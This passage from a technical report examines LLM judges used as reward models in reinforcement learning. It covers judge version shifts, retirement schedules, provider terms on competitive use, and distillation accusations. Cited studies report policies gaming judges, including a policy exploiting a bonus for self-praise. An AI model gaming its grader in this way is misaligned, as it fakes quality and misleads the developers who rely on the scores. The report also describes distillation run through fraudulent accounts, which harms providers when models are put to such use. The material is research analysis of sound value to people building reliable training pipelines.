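The method does not correct the judge's errors either. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, but they assume the grader's verdicts are correct. A grader that accepts half-met criteria could also accept half-met versions of the new criteria. Rezaei and colleagues also did not track the gap between the training judge and an independent panel, so their results don't show whether OnlineRubrics would reduce the exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

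OnlineRubrics also adds calls to o3-mini for every prompt, and o3-mini supplies some of the criteria used to train the policy during the run. A developer who wants to keep control of the criteria would have to review them as they appear.

### What an in-house judge would share

An in-house judge would share most of these faults. A rubric with no criterion for brevity has the same gap whichever judge applies it, and the open-weight judges in the study by Feuer and colleagues followed their own scores less closely than the hosted ones did. Preference leakage also doesn't depend on who owns the judge, because it comes from the relationship between the judge and the training data.

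Policies also exploit open-weight judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used Qwen3.5-27B to grade answers and added a bonus for a feature such as self-praise. A small policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The experiment shows that policies can find a judge's bias, but it doesn't measure how biased ordinary judges are.

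The owner of a judge can do more to repair it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) deals with judges whose verdict on one criterion changes when other criteria are in the same call. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion in separate calls as in a joint call for only 36% of HealthBench answers. The paper's method trains the judge to assess each criterion in a joint call as it would if given that criterion alone. It compares the token probabilities of two copies of the judge, one given the whole rubric and the other given a single criterion.

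On a set of research questions, this training raised the share of answers on which Qwen3-8B's verdicts fully matched from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, the share rose from 22% to 34% for Qwen3-8B but did not improve for Qwen3-32B. A developer who uses an outside judge can't retrain it this way, but can avoid the interference by paying for separate calls. An owner can also keep the repaired judge unchanged, whereas a provider may replace an outside judge, which could shift the scores even if the developer's rubric stays the same.

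## What happens when the provider changes or withdraws the judge?

Providers routinely replace outside judges with new versions or withdraw them. A new version may score the same answers differently, and if the judge is withdrawn, the developer has to find another. The harm to training depends less on whether the new judge is stricter than on whether it ranks answers in the same order and can still distinguish between them.

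### How a hosted judge changes

The name a developer uses to call a hosted judge may not always refer to the same model. Google's *model versions* describes an alias that always points to the latest stable model. A developer who uses such an alias gets a new judge whenever Google releases a new stable model, without changing any code. A dated name such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101 refers to a single version.

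Naming an exact model doesn't always keep the judge the same, because the provider can send requests to a newer model instead. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and those for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. This kind of rerouting lets training continue under a different judge without an error to alert the developer.

Providers may cut off a customer over contract terms, but they also retire models on a schedule. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to it fail. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that also sells access to Claude models, sets its own retirement dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, left Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement makes models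 unavailable to researchers for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. A developer complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that this came "without required notice".

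The shutdown includes gpt-4o-mini, which supplied the rewards in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and of Rezaei and colleagues, and in half of the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. Repeating that work with the same judge after January will require dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers only in some cases. Customers who fine-tuned one of these models lose their version on the same day.

A provider can also change which settings a judge accepts. Many developers set a judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that its verdicts vary less between calls. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. Earlier versions return the error only for certain models, including Claude 4.7 and later, and only when the temperature differs from its default.

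### A judge as a measuring function

A version shift is a change in scores caused by replacing one version of a judge with another while the answers stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge as a function that turns an answer x into a score:

score(x) = g(w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + b)

Here each z is the judge's assessment of x on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is the weight the judge gives that criterion. The constant b sets how lenient or strict the judge is overall, and g converts the total into a score on the grading scale. A new version of the judge can change b, the weights or g, and each change causes a different kind of failure.

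If only b changes, every total rises or falls by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. A developer can correct for this by shifting the old scores by that amount.

If the relative weights of the criteria change, some answers swap places in the ranking. Suppose an old judge gives soundness a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3, and a new one gives them 0.4 and 0.6. A research proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty falls from 6.8 to 5.6, while one with 5 and 8 rises from 5.9 to 6.8. A third proposal with 6.8 on both criteria scores 6.8 under either judge. No table can convert old scores to new ones, because an old score of 6.8 can correspond to a new score of 5.6 or 6.8.

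If g becomes almost flat, the judge may still assess each answer differently, but it gives nearly all of them the same score, and no correction can recover the differences.

A developer sees only the scores, not the judge's weights or its assessments of the criteria, so the model helps identify the kind of failure but not which criterion the new version weights more heavily.

### Three upgrades with frozen weights

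Zhang and Yang tested this on three pairs of open-weight models, each pair an older and a newer version from the same family. They chose open-weight models so that they could freeze the weights. A hosted model's scores can also shift when the provider changes the software or hardware that runs it, so a test on hosted models cannot isolate the effect of new weights.

The judges scored proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the submissions' soundness and identified their flaws. Forty-eight proposals, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, served as anchors, a fixed set for comparing versions. The main comparison used a separate pool of 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral.

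In the results below, the change in mean score is in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of the sound and flawed anchors, in the same units. The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean score | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
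| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank correlation, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation, old with itself | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen's new version mainly shifted scores by a roughly constant amount. It was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient on both the anchors and the pool. Switching to it also replaced 37% of the top-scoring proposals, but much of that was noise, since rescoring the pool with the old version replaced 24%.

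The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals in a different order. Its average score changed by only 0.11, which could be due to chance, but it was stricter by 0.80 on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient by 0.43 on the highest third. It was also a better judge. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. An upgrade can therefore disrupt a ranking by making the judge more accurate.

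Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, so its scores no longer separated most of them. It still wrote a different explanation for each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound anchors from flawed ones. The 59% turnover is less reliable than the finding about identical scores, because with so many ties the top 30% depends largely on how the software breaks them. A second analysis in the paper implies a turnover of about 34%. The old version was also inconsistent, replacing 38% of its own selection on a second pass.

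Changing the temperature did not restore Mistral's scores, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly did. Rewording raised the standard deviation of the anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. On 48 pieces of code, half of them with an inserted bug, version 3.2's scores did not collapse, though it was more lenient than version 3.1 by 0.79 standard deviations. A developer therefore can't judge an upgrade by its results on someone else's task.

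The researchers also tested whether the versions disagreed because of differences in factual knowledge. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, though the true effect could be zero, and lists of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. Adding background information to the prompt is therefore unlikely to undo a version shift.

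Newer versions were not consistently stricter. Two pairs of hosted models that the researchers tested later also differed in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the pool, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash by 0.42 on the anchors.

### Hosted judges and student essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested hosted judges on a much larger scale. Twelve models on Amazon Bedrock scored 2,377 school essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English, at a total cost of about $460. Most of them scored each essay three times. The Portuguese essays came from practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has a scale of 0 to 1,000, and allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer model:

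| Older → newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. One Sonnet upgrade made the judge more lenient and the next made it much stricter, so a developer could not have predicted the second change from the first. These figures reflect both the new weights and any differences in how Amazon served the models.

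Sunkavalli's account lost access to Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. He found out when it failed to score any of the 12 test essays he sent to every judge at intervals. By 22 January 2027, when Anthropic retires Opus 4.5, three of the six Claude models in the study will no longer be available on Anthropic's own platforms.

Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. One was that correcting for each judge's strictness would change which judges agreed best with human scores. The correction swapped some judges in the ranking, but no swap was larger than chance could explain. The test could only have detected large swaps, so smaller real ones remain possible.

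He had also expected "silent drift", in which a new version changes the average score but not the judge's agreement with human scores. In four of the five comparisons, agreement changed too. A developer who monitors only agreement would therefore notice many version shifts, but not whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked whether upgrades make judges more accurate. On four datasets, they compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. Between neighbouring Qwen3 models, accuracy clearly improved only from the smallest (1.7 billion parameters) to the next (4 billion), and only on two of the four datasets. No MiniMax release was clearly more accurate than the one before it. The latest, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were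 swapped. Accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts change, so these results do not show that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable as judges.

### What each failure would do to GRPO

None of these studies trained a policy while its judge changed, so the effects described here are inferred from how GRPO calculates advantages.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a judge update that shifts every score by the same amount does no harm as long as one version grades the whole group.

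The first condition fails if the provider switches versions in the middle of a batch. The four answers to the museum prompt scored 0.7, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. If a new version that scores 0.3 higher grades only the first and third answers, the scores become 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The third answer's advantage then rises from −0.34 to about 0.15, so training reinforces an answer it should discourage.

The second condition often fails with yes-or-no rubrics. A more lenient judge marks some borderline criteria as met that the old judge marked as unmet. This raises the scores of only the answers that nearly met those criteria, rather than raising every score by a fixed amount.

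A shift in the judge's baseline also matters when a developer uses the scores themselves, not just the differences within a group. For example, some developers keep only training examples that score above a threshold. A developer tracking average reward would see it fall by 13% of the scale after the upgrade from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, even if the policy had not changed.

A change in the order of the scores does more damage because it redirects training. If the new judge swaps the scores of rollouts 2 and 3, their advantages also swap, and the policy learns to write more answers like rollout 3 and fewer like rollout 2. Earlier updates pushed the policy in the opposite direction, so some of that training is wasted. If the new judge is better, as the newer Gemma was, the policy may eventually improve, but the goal will have changed without the developer deciding to change it.

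When a judge distinguishes less finely between rollouts, most of the training signal disappears and the rest is distorted. Suppose a judge gives the same score to 93% of rollouts, independently of one another. All 16 rollouts in a group then receive that score about 31% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Another 38% of groups contain exactly one rollout with a different score. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of about +3.9 or −3.9, however small the difference in score, so a single stray grade could determine the whole update for that prompt. In practice, more groups would probably tie completely, because rollouts for one prompt resemble each other more than research proposals do.

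### Pinned versions and anchor sets

The simplest precaution is to call the judge by a dated name rather than an alias that the provider can point to a different model. A dated name does not protect the developer if the provider retires the model or changes its serving software, which is why Zhang and Yang treat their results for dated GPT versions as descriptive.

A developer can detect many changes by keeping an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that the judge rescores at intervals. In tests by Sunkavalli, comparing the scores that two versions of the judge gave the same 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

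Zhang and Yang propose a check that also identifies the type of failure. It uses about 200 calls on 48 anchors, and asks three questions in order:

1. Does more than half of the set get the same score, or is the separation between good and bad anchors below 0.30? If so, the judge has lost resolution and the developer should not use it.
2. Do the old and new versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a second pass? If so, the order has changed, and the developer should score everything again or keep the old judge.
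3. Do the versions disagree about which answers pass on more than 10% of the set? If so, the origin has moved and the developer should recalibrate.

About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked properly, if the set included both good and bad examples. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. The check indicated that both pairs needed recalibration. The GPT versions disagreed on whether a proposal passed in 33% of cases in the larger pool, compared with 12.5% on the anchors, so testing on the anchors revealed the problem but underestimated its size.

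For GRPO, a sensible anchor set would contain several rollouts for each of a few dozen prompts, because GRPO compares rewards within each prompt's group of rollouts. A judge that can tell excellent proposals from bad ones may still fail to distinguish between sixteen similar answers.

A retirement notice limits how long the developer has to run these checks. After the shutdown, the developer can't collect the old judge's scores on the anchors, which are the basis for comparison, or follow the advice to keep using the old judge. Moving to another company's model may be more disruptive than an upgrade. In Zhang and Yang's tests, rankings from models of different families had a median correlation of only 0.30, and switching families replaced 40% to 77% of the top 30%.

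### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration converts one judge's scores to the scale of another judge or of human graders. The simplest method subtracts the average difference between the two on a set of anchors, which are items both have scored. In Sunkavalli's simulations, recalibrating each model version on 100 human-scored essays usually reduced the false 133-point fall in scores between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to an error of no more than 13 points.

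Individual scores improved much less. The typical error against human scores, averaged over the twelve judges, fell from 191 points to 160 with this method, and to 154 with a method that also adjusted the spread of the scores. Scoring each essay several times made the judge's scores more stable but did not correct its bias.

The shift can also differ in size between good and bad answers, so a single correction cannot fix it. Relative to human graders, judges were harsher on stronger essays than on weaker ones in two of the four sets of English essays, and harsher on the weaker ones in a third.

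Zhang and Yang found similar limits. Even a linear conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. For the GPT pair, recalibration reduced disagreement about which proposals passed, from 33% to 19%, but could not change which ones made the top 30%, because it preserved the old judge's ranking. Recalibration is therefore a poor remedy for GRPO, because it mainly corrects a uniform shift, which GRPO already cancels, and cannot reverse a change in ranking. It is more useful for thresholds, reward charts and comparisons between training runs.

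### Telling a changed judge from a worse policy

A falling reward may mean that the policy has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell these apart in finished products, where companies use LLM judges to monitor quality. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger one scores a sample. In the main configuration, the strong judge also re-scores one of 200 human-labelled anchors after every five answers. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can move their scores away from the human labels.

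The method accumulates evidence like a gambler whose stake grows only if the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and after each anchor the method multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − g),

where g is the current gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, q is the average gap when monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge has not changed, the stake does not grow on average. A second bet covers changes in the opposite direction. With five dimensions of quality there are ten bets, and the method raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100. This keeps the chance of a false alarm below 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

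A separate alarm is triggered by falling quality in new answers. If only this quality alarm goes off, the method treats the system as the cause. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or up to 300 answers after the quality alarm, the method treats the judge as the cause.

Li tested the method by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on a set of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries, after a median of about 500 answers. It never attributed the change to the system, partly because a more lenient judge cannot trigger an alarm for falling quality.

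In a harder test, which used a stricter grading prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in every run on summaries. By comparison, the common practice of rerunning a standard statistical test after each new score raised false alarms in 67% to 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

The method's reliability depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors, re-scored after every 20 answers, it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores, the method with 50 anchors wrongly attributed the change to the system being judged in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers. A training team that made the same error might discard a good policy.

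The anchor half of the method should carry over to training, though Li did not test it there. Plesner and colleagues graded 960 answers per update, so a delay of 500 answers would be about half an update, with one extra call for every five rollouts. The other half is harder to adapt because it compares new answers with a fixed standard of quality, and a policy's answers are meant to change during training. The method also attributes the change to the judge when both the judge and the system have changed, so a developer who gets that result still has to check the policy with a different judge.

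## Do providers allow their models to be used as reward models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that can grade another model's outputs during training, but all three forbid customers to use that access to build a competing AI model. This clearly prohibits a rival laboratory from using a frontier model to supply its rewards. It is less clear whether a company may train a model for its own staff this way, or an academic may train one for a paper, because the contracts do not define what counts as competing.

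### What the contracts restrict

In the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI forbids them to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with" its products and services, apart from what it calls a "Permitted Exception". A new version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's April 2026 version for US government customers has the same clause. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT users, OpenAI includes a similar ban and also forbids extracting output automatically, so a developer isn't allowed to run a grading script through a personal ChatGPT account.

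Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, forbid customers to use the company's services to create a rival product, which includes training a rival AI model, unless Anthropic expressly approves. Google's terms also restrict using its Gemini models to build a competing model.

A grade almost certainly counts as an output. OpenAI defines Output as "output from the Services based on the Input", and Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which use the same competition clause as its commercial terms, define outputs as responses to what the customer submits. Even a one-word verdict on a rubric criterion fits both definitions. The question matters less for Anthropic's clause, which restricts what customers may use the service for. Having Claude grade a rival chatbot's training run would breach it whether or not a grade is an output.

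Both companies let customers own their outputs, but a developer who owns the grades can still be bound by a promise not to train a competing model on them. Someone who downloads published grades may never have made that promise, although Anthropic also forbids its customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competing model.

It is also unclear whether the restrictions cover evaluation. A developer who uses a judge only to choose between finished versions of a model is arguably using the judge's output to "develop" the model.

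### Rivals, internal models and research

According to Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, customers may train tools that do not compete with Claude, such as sentiment classifiers, information extractors and summarisers. They may not train general-purpose chatbots or "models designed for open-ended text generation".

The second prohibition is awkward for reward modelling because developers mostly need LLM judges for open-ended text. A hospital could use Claude's labels to train a classifier that sorts patients' messages. If it used Claude's grades to train an assistant that drafts replies to those messages, the assistant would generate open-ended text, but the hospital would not be selling it. The help page does not make clear which of these two facts matters more.

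The page is also inconsistent. It first bars customers from training any AI model without written permission, then allows non-competing models without mentioning permission. Its list of prohibited uses includes "using Outputs as training targets", yet a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels uses those outputs as targets. Read literally, this phrase would forbid labelling data for a reward model more clearly than grading rollouts, because a policy trained on graded rollouts still learns from its own answers. The contract's clause on competing models covers both uses.

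OpenAI's exception allows customers to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided that they do not distribute the models or sell them to third parties. A company's own reward model could plausibly qualify if it only returns a score. A generative reward model fits the description less well because it also writes text.

The exception might not cover a policy trained with the reward model. A company might train an internal reward model on GPT-5.5's labels and then use it to train a chatbot for sale. The agreement does not specify whether this indirect use of OpenAI's output counts as using it to develop the chatbot. Publishing the reward model would take it outside the exception, so anyone who published a model like UltraRM today would have to argue that it does not compete with OpenAI.

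The exception also lets customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's services. This is the clearest permission to train a text-generating model, but the customer still depends on OpenAI, which can retire the model.

Neither company's clause exempts academic research. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), Nathan Lambert recalls that academics and open-model builders in the United States used to worry about these terms, and that the worry faded in 2024. He adds that no provider had taken action against a smaller model builder. Researchers, including Gunjal and colleagues, have openly published experiments in which OpenAI models graded open-weight models during training.

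However, a provider that tolerates a practice has not given permission for it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* state that a delay in enforcing a provision does not waive the right to enforce it later. Under its business agreement, OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, in some cases without notice. A customer who breaches the restrictions also loses the usual protection against claims for lost profits. The agreement still caps total liability at the previous year's fees, except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

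### Claude as DeepSeek's alleged grader

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude to improve their own models. It said they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of these exchanges, or about 1%. According to Anthropic, in some of them Claude graded answers against rubrics and so served as a reward model. In others, it laid out its reasoning or answered politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. Anthropic did not publish how many exchanges involved grading.

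Lambert wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 samples barely amount to a substantive experiment in training a language model, and that their effect on its next model would be negligible. He thought a small team had probably been trying out rubrics. He considered live grading of rollouts extremely unlikely because the access was spread over so many accounts.

The scale of live grading supports his view. The medical run by Rezaei and colleagues needed about a million calls to its judge to train small models on a single domain, nearly seven times DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges. But 150,000 verdicts would be a larger set of reward-model labels than any of the human-labelled datasets that Cui and colleagues compared with UltraFeedback. If most of DeepSeek's exchanges were grading, they could have trained a useful reward model, though probably not a frontier policy.

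When TechInformed reported the accusation, none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered journalists' requests for comment. The case is also little help in understanding the terms for ordinary customers, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so DeepSeek would have broken Anthropic's rules whatever it used the model for.

### The advisory and OpenAI's account

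In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

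The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. Lambert had concluded in February that it was not a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities, though he thought the much larger volumes attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model. He stressed that in reinforcement learning a policy must generate its own answers, which takes most of the computing power, and that another model's text can't replace those answers.

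The advisory gets at least one date wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 appeared. This error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, though it does not refute the general accusation.

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described on 30 September a campaign that tried to extract protected reasoning from its models. Protected reasoning is the internal record that a model makes while working through a task. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

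OpenAI's definition of adversarial distillation is broad enough to include grading. It covers any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another, and a judge's grades improve the policy even if the policy is never given any of the judge's text.

### What the defences mean for lawful users

On 12 October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence showed new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company measured this by the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure does not show whether unauthorised grading has fallen, because a judge can return a useful verdict without revealing any reasoning.

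Lawful customers can't read that reasoning either. Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, that it returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Lambert believes that fear of distillation also led Google to hide Gemini's reasoning, which early research had built on. A developer can still ask a judge to explain its grade, but the explanation may leave out what decided it. Without the full reasoning, developers have more trouble finding out why a judge keeps crediting bad answers, and they can't train a reward model on that reasoning.

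Anthropic now also rejects a request if the customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before a reasoning block. The rule applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For four other recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

Most graders should be unaffected by the rule because they send each answer in a fresh conversation. It could affect a judge that grades several criteria in one conversation while its software rewrites earlier messages to save space. The developer can drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes, and so the cost.

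Filters that look for distillation may cause more trouble. In February, Anthropic said the typical signs of distillation were huge volumes concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and content valuable for training. A lawful grading run has all of these, since it may send the same rubric template a million times. Anthropic also looks for prompts that draw out step-by-step reasoning, and a judge's prompt often asks for a detailed justification.

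Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, but that customers may still have to pay for a blocked request. If that rate applied evenly to requests, a run of a million calls would lose fewer than 1,000 verdicts, and the fees for them would be small. But grading looks more like distillation than most traffic does, so the rate could be higher, and the filters might mainly block certain kinds of prompt. As with other failed calls, the training software should not record a blocked request as an unmet criterion.

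The NSA, CISA and FBI also advised American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful to them. A developer flagged by mistake could then receive plausible but unreliable grades and train on them, whereas a block would at least produce an error. Regularly rescoring a set of anchor answers might reveal large changes, but small or occasional ones could be mistaken for the judge's normal inconsistency. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers.

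### Who may use the strongest graders?

Providers give commercial and safety reasons for their restrictions. Anthropic argues that customers who train competing models use its investment to undercut it. It also warns that models trained on Claude's outputs may gain dangerous abilities, such as in biology or hacking, without Anthropic's safeguards. It adds that distillation weakens US export controls on advanced chips by giving Chinese laboratories another way to catch up.

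The commercial argument applies to grading as much as to copying answers, because a rival that pays to use an accurate judge avoids the cost of developing one. The safety argument depends more on what the judge is grading. Training on accurate verdicts on hacking tasks could make an unsafe model more capable. But when a judge applies a medical rubric, the developer chooses the criteria, which can include refusing dangerous requests.

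The main objection is that these rules let a few companies decide who may train with the best judges. OpenAI and Anthropic can grade with their own strongest models, including unreleased ones, while other developers need permission from a potential competitor. Anthropic's terms set no criteria for granting permission. ConductAtlas notes that US antitrust law might apply if a provider used such a clause to shut out competition.

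Critics also question whether AI companies are in a position to complain. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside claims by thousands of authors that the company had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion.

How much the restrictions limit developers depends on the task. A developer whose judge only checks answers against a detailed rubric can often use an open-weight model, which comes with a licence but no provider who can suspend the account. A developer training a model to write proofs without reference solutions has fewer good alternatives, because smaller judges accept more flawed proofs. Lambert expects leading laboratories to keep selling access to their models, and thinks it is almost impossible to fully prevent customers from training on the outputs. If he is right, the restrictions will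 mainly deter developers who want to comply with their contracts.

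## Why is a prompted judge hard to deploy as a standalone reward model?

A judge can grade answers accurately and still make an awkward reward model, because a training run needs more than correct verdicts. It needs a reward model that:

- scores any answer to any prompt
- separates answers of similar quality
- gives scores that are comparable from one call to the next
- is fast enough not to hold up each update
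- stays the same for the whole run

A reward model fitted to preferences, such as UltraRM, does most of this by design. But Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models found that such models often perform poorly on subjects, difficulty levels and answer formats that differ from their training data. On some reasoning tasks, generative reward models typically do better than fitted ones with the same base model. A developer therefore has good reason to want a judge as the reward model, but has to compensate for the features it lacks.

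### A rubric for every prompt

Many judges work best with a rubric, but a rubric written for one prompt is usually no use for another. The museum rubric, for example, can't be used to grade an answer about sodium bicarbonate. Chen and colleagues call such rubrics task-grounded, meaning that they are valid only for the task they were written for.

Writing a rubric for each prompt is manageable when the developer knows all the training prompts in advance. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write five to seven criteria for each research question before training began, and kept them fixed. When new prompts keep arriving, for example from users, the judge can't score an answer until another model has written a rubric. The developer then has to deploy a rubric writer as well as a judge, and keep both fast and unchanged. Some developers train their own rubric writer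 for this reason.

Using one general rubric for every task would remove the need for a writer. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics of this kind, based on fixed principles or professional standards. But in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, generic criteria did worse than prompt-specific ones.

Separate rubrics also make scores hard to compare between prompts, since 0.7 on an easy rubric may reflect a worse answer than 0.5 on a demanding one. GRPO compares scores only within the same prompt, but a developer who keeps only training examples scoring above 0.7 would partly be selecting prompts with easy rubrics.

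### Comparing answers in pairs

Judges often compare answers more reliably than they score them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on text descriptions from reinforcement-learning environments, where the researchers knew the true returns. Both judges were more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring each one. The stronger judge was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking a group, but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. When scoring, it gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs tied, compared with 2.7% when ranking.

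A group of n rollouts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so judging every pair among 16 rollouts takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried four schemes that need fewer comparisons while training an agent to plan trips. They used groups of eight rollouts and measured how often the policy's plans beat reference plans from commercial models. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 16.4% of the time.

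| Scheme | Comparisons for 8 rollouts | Comparisons for 16 rollouts | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Single anchor | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |

The anchor scheme compares every rollout with one reference rollout, which the policy generates by always choosing its most probable next token. This gives little information about small differences between the other rollouts. The Swiss system runs a few rounds, each pairing rollouts with the same number of wins. Double elimination removes a rollout after two defeats. Its first pairings are random, so good rollouts can be paired early and eliminate each other.

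The seeded knockout avoids this by first ranking the rollouts roughly with the anchor scheme, then keeping the top ones apart in the draw. Its win rate came within half a point of the rate from comparing all pairs, using half as many comparisons. With 16 rollouts, it would need a quarter as many. Zhang and colleagues judged every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls for each scheme.

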